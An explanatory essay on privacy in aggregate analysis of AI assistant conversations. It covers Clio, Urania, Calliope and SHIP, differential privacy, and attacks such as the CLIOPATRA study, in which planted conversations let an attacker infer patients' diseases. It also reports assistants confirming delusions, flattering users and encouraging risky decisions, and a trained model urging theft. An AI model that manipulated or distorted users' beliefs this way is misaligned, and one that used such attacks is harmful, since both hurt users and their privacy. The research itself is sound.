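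### Working out a suppressed count

An intruder can sometimes recover a number that the company withheld. If the published categories cover every conversation in a cluster, the missing count is the total minus the rest, as in Anthropic's example of one conversation with high frustration. This is easiest with yes-or-no questions. If a cluster has 400 conversations and the table shows 397 answers of "no", the other three must be "yes", even if the company leaves that row out.

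One remedy is to withhold a second, larger category, so that a reader can recover only the sum of the two. Another is to pool the withheld conversations with those the model couldn't classify, as Anthropic does within each work task in its Economic Index data. A reader then learns only an upper limit on the size of the hidden categories. Both remedies make the data less informative for honest readers.

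Anthropic treats a recovered count as a privacy harm only when it leads to one of the four harms. That seems right, since learning that one unknown person was very frustrated doesn't expose anyone. The three recovered "yes" answers would even be useful to a safety analyst.

A lower minimum makes the problem worse when researchers combine facets. Each added facet, such as country or emotional state, divides a cluster into smaller cells, and a lower minimum lets more of these cells through. Anthropic thinks an intruder would gain little by combining separate studies, because each study uses a new random sample from its own period. It would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or supported research that follows users over time. Such research would also be the best way to study manipulation that builds up over months.

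### Tests on synthetic conversations

Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how much cluster summaries leak. In *CanaryBench*, Deep Mehta of Adobe planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics. The summaries quoted examples from each cluster. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had summaries that leaked at least one. When Mehta set a minimum of 25 conversations and added a filter to mask identifiers, the leaks fell to zero.

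The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter's patterns covered strings like the planted ones and Clio's summaries aren't supposed to quote users at all. Mehta also tested both defences together, so the result doesn't show how much the minimum contributed.

The defences reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, but those 32 still contained about 93% of the planted strings. The minimum had removed many topics but few conversations, as one would expect if the removed topics were rare.

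*CLIOPATRA* tested a system much closer to the real one. Its three researchers, from University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google Research, ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and 100 synthetic medical conversations, each for a different invented patient. They then played an attacker who knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom, could plant conversations in the data, and tried to learn the patient's disease from the cluster summaries.

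A language model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22% of patients. When Claude models ran the copied system, the attack found the right disease for 34% or 39%, depending on how the attacker searched the summaries. An attacker who answered only when a summary gave a clear result could answer for 17% of patients and was right every time. The paper's headline figure, nearly 100% precision on up to 65% of conversations, comes from Qwen models, for which nobody had adjusted Clio's prompts.

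The attack weakened as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it produced clear answers for 26% of patients among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even among 100,000, all of the clear answers were correct, while guessing would be right 53% of the time. The researchers consider it a serious breach to expose even a few patients with certainty, which is a fair standard for medical secrets.

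The first privacy layer was weak even without the attack. Claude 3 Haiku, the model in Clio's original design, left the disease in its short answers for 49 of the 100 patients. Clio's prompts don't list diseases among the details to remove, but a disease can expose an unnamed patient if an intruder already knows the patient's age, gender and symptoms.

The privacy auditor did worst. The researchers gave it 163 clusters from which they had correctly extracted a disease, and it rated none of them unacceptable. It gave 57.7% of them the top score, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that ages, genders and symptoms are common. Using a stronger model as the auditor did not help. These results are compatible with the auditor's 98% score in the test by Tamkin and colleagues, which measured whether it could recognise private details in the text. An auditor that reads only a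 cluster's description can't judge how much that description reveals to someone who already knows something about the person.

The researchers also attacked Urania, a system built at Google that adds random noise to achieve differential privacy. This is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the published output, and a smaller value of ε (epsilon) means a stricter limit. They measured how often the attacker's confident answers were right:

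| Models running the system | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |

Even the loose setting of 25 protected the patients much better than the auditor did. The researchers caution that both settings would probably be too weak as a worst-case guarantee, and that Urania loses a good deal of useful detail even at these settings. They also report that Urania's developers had earlier tried to detect whether one conversation was in Clio's data, and mostly failed. Clio seems fairly resistant to people who only read its output, but much less so to people who can add to its input.

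### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the aggregate data from its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic commissioned a team from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which studies privacy from the attacker's side, to test the data. The team received the clusters, the threat model and $1,000 in Claude credits, and had two weeks to identify users or break the threat model in some other way.

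The testers identified nobody and found no violation. However, they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because its description contained phrases unique to the project. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project and nothing pointed to any of them. It still announced that it will raise the minimums substantially, generate descriptions less likely to keep distinctive phrases, and use the testers' linking method on its own future releases.

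Changing how the descriptions are written seems a better remedy for this problem than raising the minimums. Anthropic calls higher minimums the most effective remedy, and they probably are if the only aim is to prevent identification. But they also hide every other group below the new threshold, including groups of people the assistant has harmed.

The audit is good evidence about these clusters, but the testers examined finished data and couldn't plant conversations in it. Anthropic considers planting possible but impractical. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. Planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

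A later version of *CLIOPATRA* replies that the pilot itself weakens this argument. Outside researchers, and people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and the published summaries give them a reason to attack. Clio's privacy then depends mainly on how hard it is to insert very many conversations, possibly millions. The paper says malicious actors reportedly do this routinely, citing Anthropic's own September 2026 report on misuse.

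Anthropic's best argument is probably random sampling, which leaves out most conversations whatever an attacker plants. But in a 1% sample, someone who has discussed an illness in 50 conversations has a 39% chance that at least one is included, so sampling gives less protection to people who confide in an assistant more often. A lower minimum would also let an attacker meet it with fewer planted accounts.

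### Is the minimum needed inside the company?

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant, had been mildly surprised that Anthropic didn't use a provable form of privacy for Clio, but he hadn't criticised it publicly because nobody had demonstrated a real risk. After the attack in *CLIOPATRA*, he argued in a post called *Research highlight* that people should hold privacy claims to the standard of cryptography, where nobody takes a new protocol seriously without a clear account of the attackers it can withstand. Tamkin and colleagues had measured leftover personal details and risks to groups, but had missed the possibility of planted data.

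In a footnote, Desfontaines adds that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly, probably has reasonable internal security, and analyses only a sample. He objects that Anthropic's privacy analysis relies on none of these points and presents Clio as safe by design, which suggests that it would also be safe in a more open setting.

This is the best argument for a lower minimum, but it applies only while the output stays inside the company. Anthropic had already released aggregate data through its Economic Index, and in August 2026 it published the aggregates from all three pilot studies. A company can't take back a published table, and an intruder can return to it years later with better tools and more information about the people in it.

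### What a higher minimum costs

Raising the minimum increases the number of people an assistant must harm before the pattern appears. The table below continues the invented example from the previous section, with a 1% sample and five relevant conversations per affected user. It assumes that all affected users fall into one cluster of their own, which is the best case for detection.

| Minimum users per cluster | Affected users for an even chance of appearing | Affected users for a 95% chance |
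|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 100 | about 180 |
| 25 | about 500 | about 680 |
| 50 | about 1,000 | about 1,260 |
| 100 | about 2,000 | about 2,380 |

A harm that affects 1,000 people would almost certainly appear with a minimum of 25 but almost certainly not with a minimum of 100. According to *CLIOPATRA*, OpenAI uses the higher minimum and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users, though its system sorts conversations into fixed categories and doesn't write open-ended summaries.

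A company could compensate for a higher minimum by analysing more conversations. With a 10% sample and a minimum of 100, about 240 affected users would give an even chance of meeting the minimum, fewer than with a 1% sample and a minimum of 25. But each person's conversations would be about ten times as likely to be included, so the company would give up some of the privacy protection that sampling provides.

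### Why the people most at risk are easy to identify

People in trouble tend to explain their circumstances. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula reveals little, but someone who asks whether to stop taking lithium may mention their diagnosis, a recent divorce, a custody hearing and the church that has been helping them. Few people match all of these details, so together they could identify the person. The details also matter for understanding the harm, because an investigator would want to know if the assistant was isolating people from their church.

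*CanaryBench* recommends larger minimum group sizes for sensitive areas such as mental health and legal advice. This is sensible for privacy, but an assistant can also do serious damage to a small number of people in these areas, so larger minimums would hide harm where it is most important to find it.

Fear of exposure can do harm even if nobody is identified. Mehta points out that publishing narrow clusters about stigmatised topics may discourage people from asking for help with addiction, domestic violence or a mental health crisis.

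Anthropic assumes that an attacker has only information that a member of the public could reasonably obtain, such as news archives, social media and public records. A user's controlling relative knows much more, including what medication the user takes and what their last argument was about. That relative could recognise the user from a description that fits several thousand strangers.

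## Differential privacy and small groups

How well a minimum cluster size protects people depends on how well the company guesses what an intruder already knows. Differential privacy doesn't depend on that guess, because it limits how much one person's data can change the output no matter what the intruder knows. The limit also extends to groups, though more loosely, and it applies equally to ten people who share a secret and ten people whom an assistant has harmed.

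### The definition and the Laplace mechanism

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person. A procedure $M$ that involves some randomness satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

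When δ = 0, no output can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with a person's data as without it. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. Suppose a relative thinks there is a 50% chance that a family member is in the data. Seeing the output can raise that estimate to at most 52% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99% at ε = 5. δ allows for rare failures of this limit, and people usually set it to a tiny value, such as one in a million.

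The simplest way to publish a count of users under this definition is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density is

$$f(x) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\, e^{-\varepsilon |x|}$$

One extra person moves this curve sideways by one, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Desfontaines shows on his blog that the ratio between the two probabilities therefore stays within the limit for every possible output. The noise is within 3/ε of zero 95% of the time, or ±3 users at ε = 1 and ±30 users at ε = 0.1.

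### What ten people can change

Suppose an assistant has harmed $g$ users. Start with a dataset $D_0$ that contains none of them and add them one at a time until the dataset is $D_g$. Each addition can multiply the probability of any output by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so with δ = 0

$$P[M(D_g) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[M(D_{g-1}) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{g\varepsilon}\, P[M(D_0) \in S]$$

Let $S$ be the set of outputs that would make an analyst suspect a harm. If the analyst accepts a false alarm 5% of the time, the last probability is 0.05, and the chance of noticing the harmed users is at most $0.05\,e^{g\varepsilon}$. For ten users at ε = 0.1, this is $0.05 \times e$, or about 14%. A better analysis can't raise this limit, because the inequality covers every possible use of the output.

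The Laplace mechanism reaches the limit exactly. To keep false alarms at 5% when nobody has been harmed, the analyst has to ignore any noisy count below about 23. If ten users have been harmed, the noisy count exceeds that threshold 14% of the time.

At ε = 1, the same formula gives a limit of about 1,100, which is too high to restrict a probability. Applying the argument to the outputs that raise no alarm shows that the analyst must miss the ten users at least $0.95 \times e^{-10}$ of the time, or about 0.004%. This limit allows almost certain detection, and a Laplace count achieves it. The alarm threshold falls to 2.3, and the noisy count of the ten users exceeds it 99.98% of the time.

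For a single count, ε = 1 is a decent compromise if the analyst knows what to count. It keeps the suspicious relative's confidence at or below about 73% and still lets the analyst detect a group of ten people.

### Which categories may appear at all

*Differentially private partition selection* (Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that counts its users by device model. If only one person owns a rare model, a row for that model shows that its owner is in the data, even if the count is noisy. The service can avoid this by fixing the list of rows in advance and publishing all of them, with noise added even to the zeros. If it takes the rows from the data instead, it must randomise which ones appear, which is called private partition selection. Any tool that discovers topics nobody named in advance needs something like it.

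The usual method counts the distinct users in each category, adds Laplace noise, and publishes only the categories whose noisy count is above a cut-off τ. A category with a single user must pass with a probability of at most δ. If each user belongs to one category, this means

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-\varepsilon(\tau - 1)} = \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau = 1 + \frac{\ln(1/(2\delta))}{\varepsilon}$$

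At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the cut-off is about 14 users. A much lower cut-off would be unsafe. Desfontaines gives the example of a category called "ultramarine" that contains one person. With a cut-off of 5 and ε = ln 3 (about 1.1), the noise would reveal the category 0.6% of the time, about 6,000 times the rate that δ = 10⁻⁶ allows.

Desfontaines and colleagues also worked out the best that any method could do. For small categories, the highest possible chance of publishing one with $n$ users is

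$$\pi(n) = \frac{e^{n\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta$$

This is the version of the group bound for δ above zero. Nobody can publish the name of a category that doesn't occur in the data, so the false-alarm rate is zero, and any chance of discovery comes from the δ term. If δ is also zero, discovery is impossible.

| Users in the category | Laplace noise and cut-off | Best possible method |
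|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.009% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 12 | 6% | 9% |
| 14 | 44% | 70% |
| 16 | 92% | 96% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The table uses ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The same ten users have about a 1% chance of appearing as their own category, though a directed count would almost certainly reveal them. This is partly intended, and Google Research, in *Securing private data at scale with differentially private partition selection*, describes the goal as keeping items that many users share and leaving out those that belong to one person.

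A cut-off of 14 is still lower than the minimum of 25 in the earlier invented example. But the cut-off rises to about 27 at ε = 0.5 and 132 at ε = 0.1, and a real system can seldom use all of its ε for this one step.

### How Urania works

Urania is the Google system that resisted the *CLIOPATRA* attack better than Clio did. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, set out to see if a tool like Clio could produce useful summaries with a formal guarantee. It works in five steps:

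1. A model summarises each conversation, and an embedding model turns the summary into a list of numbers, much as in Clio.
2. A private version of k-means finds the cluster centres and adds noise to them. Each conversation joins its nearest centre, but the record of which conversation went where stays secret.
3. Urania counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the count, and skips the cluster if the result is below a cut-off.
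4. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster. A model picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise, and keeps the most frequent.
5. A model writes the cluster's summary from those keywords alone.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 each use the conversations, and their ε values add up to a total called the privacy budget. The last step adds nothing to this total, because nothing computed from an already private result can weaken its guarantee. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues also built the keyword list privately from the conversations, which added another 1 to the total.

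The fixed list makes Urania much safer than Clio, since a patient's unusual disease can't reach a summary if the list has no word for it. For the same reason, Urania can't describe a harm that the list has no words for. Liu and colleagues tried four methods for building the list, and two of them keep only words that occur in many conversations, so words for a rare harm would probably be missing from those lists.

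Even if the right word is on the list, noise can push its count below that of a word nobody used. Because each conversation may contribute five keywords, the noise on each keyword's count has to be five times as large as for a single count. At the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, the noise has a scale of 5. With 200 keywords, the highest count among the unused words would typically be about 26, well above the expected count for a word that describes ten of the sampled conversations.

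### Which topics survive the noise

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a large public set of chatbot conversations and compared its summaries with those of a simplified copy of Clio. Topic coverage is the share of topics in the Clio-style summaries that also appeared in Urania's. The total ε in the table includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topic coverage |
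|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Even the "high privacy" setting has a total ε of 5, which could in principle let the relative's suspicion rise from 50% to 99%. A total ε of 1 would presumably leave very few clusters.

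Between the two loosest privacy settings, the number of summaries dropped by 11% but topic coverage dropped by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, though they caution that their tests can't determine which topics disappear. They attribute the drop in coverage to the clustering step, which finds fewer usable centres as the noise grows and puts some of them where there are no conversations. Small topics seem likely to disappear first, because a centre needs many conversations around it to stand out from the noise. But nobody has measured this, and a company that published only Urania's output would have no Clio-style summaries to compare it with.

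The study's other measures barely reflected the loss of topics. The average similarity between each Urania summary and its closest Clio-style counterpart was between 0.73 and 0.77 at every setting, and was highest at the strictest one. This measure covers only the summaries that Urania produced, so a missing topic can't lower it. A language model comparing the two kinds of summary chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because they were shorter and more focused.

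Desfontaines remarks that Urania apparently needs a privacy budget $\varepsilon$ of about 25 to be reasonably useful. At that value, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee is nearly meaningless, although the noise still made real attacks less effective.

### Newer methods

Two systems from 2026 are designed to avoid Urania's sudden losses. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) drops the embeddings and k-means. A model extracts keywords from each document, private partition selection picks the keywords that may be used, and another model proposes topics from that list. A model then sorts the documents into the topics, and the process repeats inside each topic to build a hierarchy.

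With a tighter privacy budget, fewer keywords pass the cut-off, so Calliope's topics become broader but still make sense. If no keywords pass, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. Cohen and colleagues compared Calliope with Urania at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10. Calliope did much better when a judge had to match documents to the right cluster description, and the two were about equal on cluster coherence. Calliope costs more, about $175 against $40 on a dataset of a million short requests.

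This is an improvement for common topics, but it probably changes little for rare harms, because the keyword cut-off still removes rare words. The tests also used data such as banking queries, film reviews and news articles, and included no assistant conversations.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of questions that the analyst wants answered. The system identifies the attributes needed to answer them, such as a user's symptoms or the assistant's advice, and builds a hierarchy of categories for each. Some categories come from the data, and a model proposes others to fill the gaps that the cut-off left. At ε = 1, the system correctly answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat, compared with 45% for the best existing method and 6% for Urania. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they designed SHIP for this kind of task, whereas Urania is meant for open exploration.

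The proposed categories could help with rare harms. A model might use general information about medication to suggest a category for advice to stop taking it, even if only 11 users received such advice. But the model must still name the harm in advance, so this works only for harms it suggests.

SHIP also divides its budget for building categories equally among attributes and levels. With four attributes and three levels, each step gets a twelfth of that budget, and the noise in each step is about 3.5 times as large as if that step had all of it.

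One of SHIP's failures matters for detecting manipulation that builds up gradually. When Chen and colleagues tested whether the system could recover the order of topics in synthetic conversations, it mostly lost the longer sequences, even at ε = 10. Even when the individual topics were common, each complete sequence was rare and fell below the cut-off. The system could also lose a conversation that moves from loneliness to family quarrels to secrecy about medication, because few people will have followed exactly that sequence.

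### Limits on each user's contribution

The noise needed to protect a person depends on how much that person can change the result. A count of users changes by one when somebody joins, but a count of conversations may change by hundreds. Systems that protect users therefore count each person once or limit how much each person may contribute. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, recommends counting each person once for website visits.

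Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, gives a precise version of such a limit. The system maps each record, which could be a conversation, to a fixed list of concepts, with weights that add up to at most 1. It adds up the weights from all of a user's records to get a list $z$. If the total $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is greater than a limit $B$, the system scales everything down:

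$$z \;\rightarrow\; \frac{B\,z}{\max(B, \lVert z \rVert_1)}$$

Suppose $B = 5$ and each conversation counts fully towards one concept. A light user has five conversations, and the assistant encourages a harmful decision in all of them, so this user adds 5 to the total for that harm. A heavy user has 200 conversations, ten of them harmful. The system divides all of this user's weights by 40 to bring their sum down to 5, so the ten harmful conversations add only 0.25. The heavy user had twice as many harmful conversations as the light user but adds a twentieth as much to the total.

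A system could instead keep five of the heavy user's conversations at random. The chance that at least one of the five would be harmful is about 23%. Either way, the limit removes the most data from the people who talk to the assistant most, and they may well be the ones who depend on it. An analyst could avoid this by asking one question about each person, such as whether any of their conversations contained the harm. Each of the two users would then count once. But the analyst has to choose the question first, and a system has to link each person's conversations to answer it.

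The limit on how many categories each user can appear in also affects which categories are discovered. If the limit is five, the noise on every category has to be five times as large, and the cut-off at ε = 1 rises from 14 users to about 75. Theorists are still working on this case. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) defines the best possible selection rule for users who contribute to several categories, under a variant of differential privacy that makes it easier to add up the privacy loss from many releases.

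### Protecting a conversation or a person

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation. The datasets $D$ and $D'$ in its definition differ by a single conversation, so if a user has 200 conversations, the other 199 stay in both. As Razeghi explains, one user's conversations can affect both the clustering and the statistics of several clusters, so Urania gives no fixed limit on what its output reveals about a person.

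When each conversation is a separate record, the bound on privacy loss for someone with $k$ conversations rises from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$, so the people who confide in the assistant most often have the weakest guarantee. At a total $\varepsilon$ of 5, the bound for someone with ten conversations is 50, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

Protecting people rather than individual conversations is fairer but hides more. In the invented medication example, 11 people had 30 harmful conversations. Suppose a model put all 30 into a separate category, and the cut-off at ε = 1 is 14. A system that protects conversations compares 30 with the cut-off, so the category is practically certain to appear. A system that protects people compares 11 with it, so the category has about a 2% chance of appearing.

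Most systems built for conversations currently protect a unit smaller than the user. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work, as do Cohen and colleagues. Razeghi provides it, but tested it on shop and restaurant reviews. Google has a system in production for analysing how people use AI on their devices. It protects one upload from one device, and Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, plan to make the unit more flexible.

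### The budget over time

A company that wants to catch harms early has to analyze usage repeatedly, and each analysis of the same people's data uses more of their privacy budget. Weekly reports at ε = 1 add up to ε = 52 over a year. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would limit each report to about ε = 0.02 and raise the cut-off for a new category from 14 users to about 890. With more careful accounting, in which the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of reports, the cut-off would be around 200, so a new kind of harm would still have to affect about that many people to appear in a report.

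The company can keep privacy losses from adding up across weekly reports by protecting individual conversations rather than people, since each conversation belongs to only one week. But the same people come back every week, so a system that protects them across the year has to count the privacy loss from all 52 reports. Studying manipulation that develops over months requires analyzing the same people repeatedly, which uses up the privacy budget fastest.

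Neither Urania nor Calliope solves this. Cohen and colleagues describe the difficulty as updating the topics when new ones appear, without recomputing everything or exhausting the privacy budget, while distinguishing real trends from noise. A sudden harm after a bad model update would at first look like noise, and the system could become more certain only by using more of the budget.

The system Cheu and colleagues describe enforces its limits with secure hardware, so even Google's own analysts can't get around them. Each device tags its upload with rules on what processing is allowed and how often the upload may contribute to a result. A separate service holds the decryption keys, tracks what has been used, and deletes the keys after a set time. This protects privacy very well, but an analyst who finds something worrying in Monday's results may not be able to ask a second question about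 the same uploads on Tuesday. A company that stores its conversations in the ordinary way can go back to them if its rules allow it.

### Noise in a named count

These problems are much smaller for directed counting. If the analyst names the harm in advance, its row appears in the results even if the count is zero, so partition selection isn't needed. Suppose a harm affects 0.03% of a sample of one million users, and the analyst asks one yes-or-no question per user. The table gives the range that contains the noise 95% of the time.

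| What the analyst counts | Average true count | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm among all sampled users | 300 | ±3 | ±30 |
| The harm in one of 50 countries | 6 | ±3 | ±30 |
| The harm in one country and one of four emotional states | 1.5 | ±3 | ±30 |

Sampling a different million users would change the total of 300 by up to about 34 in either direction, and even at ε = 0.1 the privacy noise adds no more uncertainty than that. The smaller rows get just as much noise, which makes their counts useless at ε = 0.1. Asking more questions increases the noise on each answer. If 20 questions share a budget of 1, each gets 0.05, and the total becomes 300 ± 60, which might still show that the harm exists but wouldn't show a modest rise or fall.

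Google has used Urania in this way on a large scale. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini, Google's assistant. It reports about 800 clusters and the rates of 21 features, such as requests to remove an object, with a total ε of at most 0.04 and δ = 0. To see which artists people imitate, the researchers used directed counting, in which they counted names from a fixed list in the prompts. The list was the 200 most-searched artists in public data.

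Random sampling helps keep the total ε that low. If a procedure with a given ε runs on a random fraction $q$ of the conversations, the ε for the whole collection falls to $\ln(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1))$. With a 1% sample, an ε of 1 becomes about 0.017.

The study measures common habits well. It found that nearly 80% of the conversations in the social and viral clusters involved people in the image. But even with 2.1 million conversations, the noise prevented precise comparisons of prompt length and wording between categories. At ε = 0.04, an analyst who accepts a 5% false alarm rate could detect a pattern found in ten conversations at most 7.5% of the time, and a pattern found in 50 at most 37% of the time. As a further precaution, Tucker-Ray and colleagues dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. These limits matter little for a study of cartoon portraits and logos, but the same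 settings would hide nearly any small group of harmed users.

Razeghi's system shows how a company could better report harms that it has already named. One version adds noise to the total for every concept on the list, then reports only the largest totals. All the noisy totals are safe to publish, so the company could report the small ones too. In the medication example, it could publish a count of 11 with an uncertainty of ±3, which a 25-user minimum would make it withhold. This is only safe for questions about all users or another large population, because a noisy count for one small support group could still expose its members.

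## Counting a named harm directly

A count of 11 ± 3 is only as reliable as the labels behind it. Before a company can add noise to a count, it needs a classifier, now often a language model, to label each conversation as involving the harm or not.

A classifier that checks the whole conversation for one harm can find the medication advice whichever cluster k-means assigned it to. The difficulties are then wording the question, handling the classifier's mistakes, and choosing what to divide the count by.

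### Questions that force a finding

Suppose an analyst worried about manipulation has a model answer "How did the assistant exploit the user's weakness?" for each of the 100,000 conversations in the invented sample. The model will produce about 100,000 descriptions of exploitation, nearly all of them false. In the appendix to its 2026 pilot, Anthropic warns that when a question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will make one even when the conversation contains no evidence for it. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might conclude that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. If asked to critique a conversation in which Claude behaved well, Claude will find something to criticise.

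The cluster-naming step, which already tends to emphasise the most concerning conversations, can then make things worse. It may label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without hedging "overconfidence". In the pilot, Anthropic withheld one facet entirely from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

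A forced question overstates harm and can also hide real cases. The 30 medication conversations would be mixed in with tens of thousands of invented faults, making them harder to find than among 1,400 family quarrels. Anthropic recommends giving the model an explicit "nothing notable" option, or using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations before clustering.

### Filtering before clustering

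The second remedy also deals with absorption. Suppose a classifier finds all 100 conversations in which the assistant encouraged a risky decision. Thirty are about medication, and in the other 70 the assistant urged people to gamble, quit their jobs or cut off relatives. The tool then clusters only these 100.

Among the family quarrels, the medication conversations would have got their own cluster only if their summaries were 3.4 times as far from the quarrels as two kinds of quarrel were from each other. Among the 100, giving the 30 medication conversations their own centre lowers the k-means sum by $\frac{30 \times 70}{100}d^2 = 21d^2$, where $d$ is their distance from the other 70. Splitting the other 70 in half lowers it by $17.5e^2$, where $e$ is the distance between the halves. The medication conversations therefore get their own cluster if $d$ is more than about $0.9e$. Even if they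 share a cluster with the other 70, the 50 examples given to the model that writes the summary will include about 15 of them, up from one.

Filtering doesn't prevent suppression, because the 30 conversations still fall short of the minimum. The company could merge the group with its nearest neighbour. Every neighbour is now also a case of risky encouragement, so the merged description would probably still be useful. The company could also run the classifier over a larger sample, because it only has to describe and cluster the few conversations that pass the filter. A sample of a million would contain about 300 of the medication conversations.

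### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used this order of steps on 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai consumer accounts, sampled at random from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often an assistant might leave people with false beliefs, value judgments that aren't their own, or actions they would regret. Since a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk of such an outcome. The risk comes in three kinds:

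- **Reality distortion potential:** the assistant may distort what the user believes, for example by confirming a delusion.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions that depend on their values, for example by sending messages the assistant has written to a lover or parent.

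They also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't harmful in themselves but may make harm more likely: vulnerability, attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority.

The analysis had four stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. It kept 110,233, or 7.35%.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each remaining conversation on all seven scales as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret.
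3. Opus wrote a structured summary of the behaviour it had found, covering the assistant's part as well as the user's for the three kinds of distortion.
4. A pipeline like Clio's clustered these summaries and described each cluster, with illustrative phrases but no extended quotations.

The third stage matters as much as the filter. Clio's usual facet would record that a user wanted help with a strange noise on the phone line, while a summary of behaviour would record that the assistant agreed the intelligence services were listening.

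The screening stage also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because Sharma and colleagues think an assistant should not empower such users. This is defensible for a study of empowerment, but it could exclude some people whom an assistant harms. For example, the screening might have removed the simulated pharmacist in Williams and colleagues' experiment, whom the trained model encouraged to steal from her own pharmacy.

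### What the study found

Severe ratings were rare on all seven scales. The rates in the table come from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it, and the last column shows each rate multiplied by the sample size.

| Scale | What a severe case looks like | Rate | In the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents facts | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 | about 1,140 |
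| Value judgment distortion potential | The user routinely hands over moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 | about 710 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | about 250 |
| Vulnerability | Acute crisis or immediate danger | 1 in 300 | about 5,000 |
| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with the assistant | 1 in 1,200 | about 1,250 |
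| Dependence | The user cannot get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 | about 600 |
| Authority | The user submits to it completely | 1 in 3,900 | about 380 |

Sharma and colleagues point out that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Opus also found signs that reality distortion had actually occurred in 0.048% of all conversations, and action distortion in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret sending a message don't always tell the assistant.

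Filtering for a harm before clustering makes its specific forms easier to see. The 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential produced 132 clusters, an average of about 55 conversations each. In one cluster, the assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that family members, colleagues or government agencies were plotting against the user. In another, it confirmed that users were prophets or divine beings. Without the filter, at the average of 100 conversations per cluster that Tamkin and colleagues assumed, the whole sample would have produced about 15,000 clusters, and the 7,200 conversations would have been 0.48% of the total. Many of the persecution cases would presumably have been grouped with conversations about phone problems or trouble at work.

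Suppression also seems to have removed few conversations. The published rates imply about 7,300 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and the clusters contain 7,200 of them. Both figures are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but the other two kinds of distortion give similar results.

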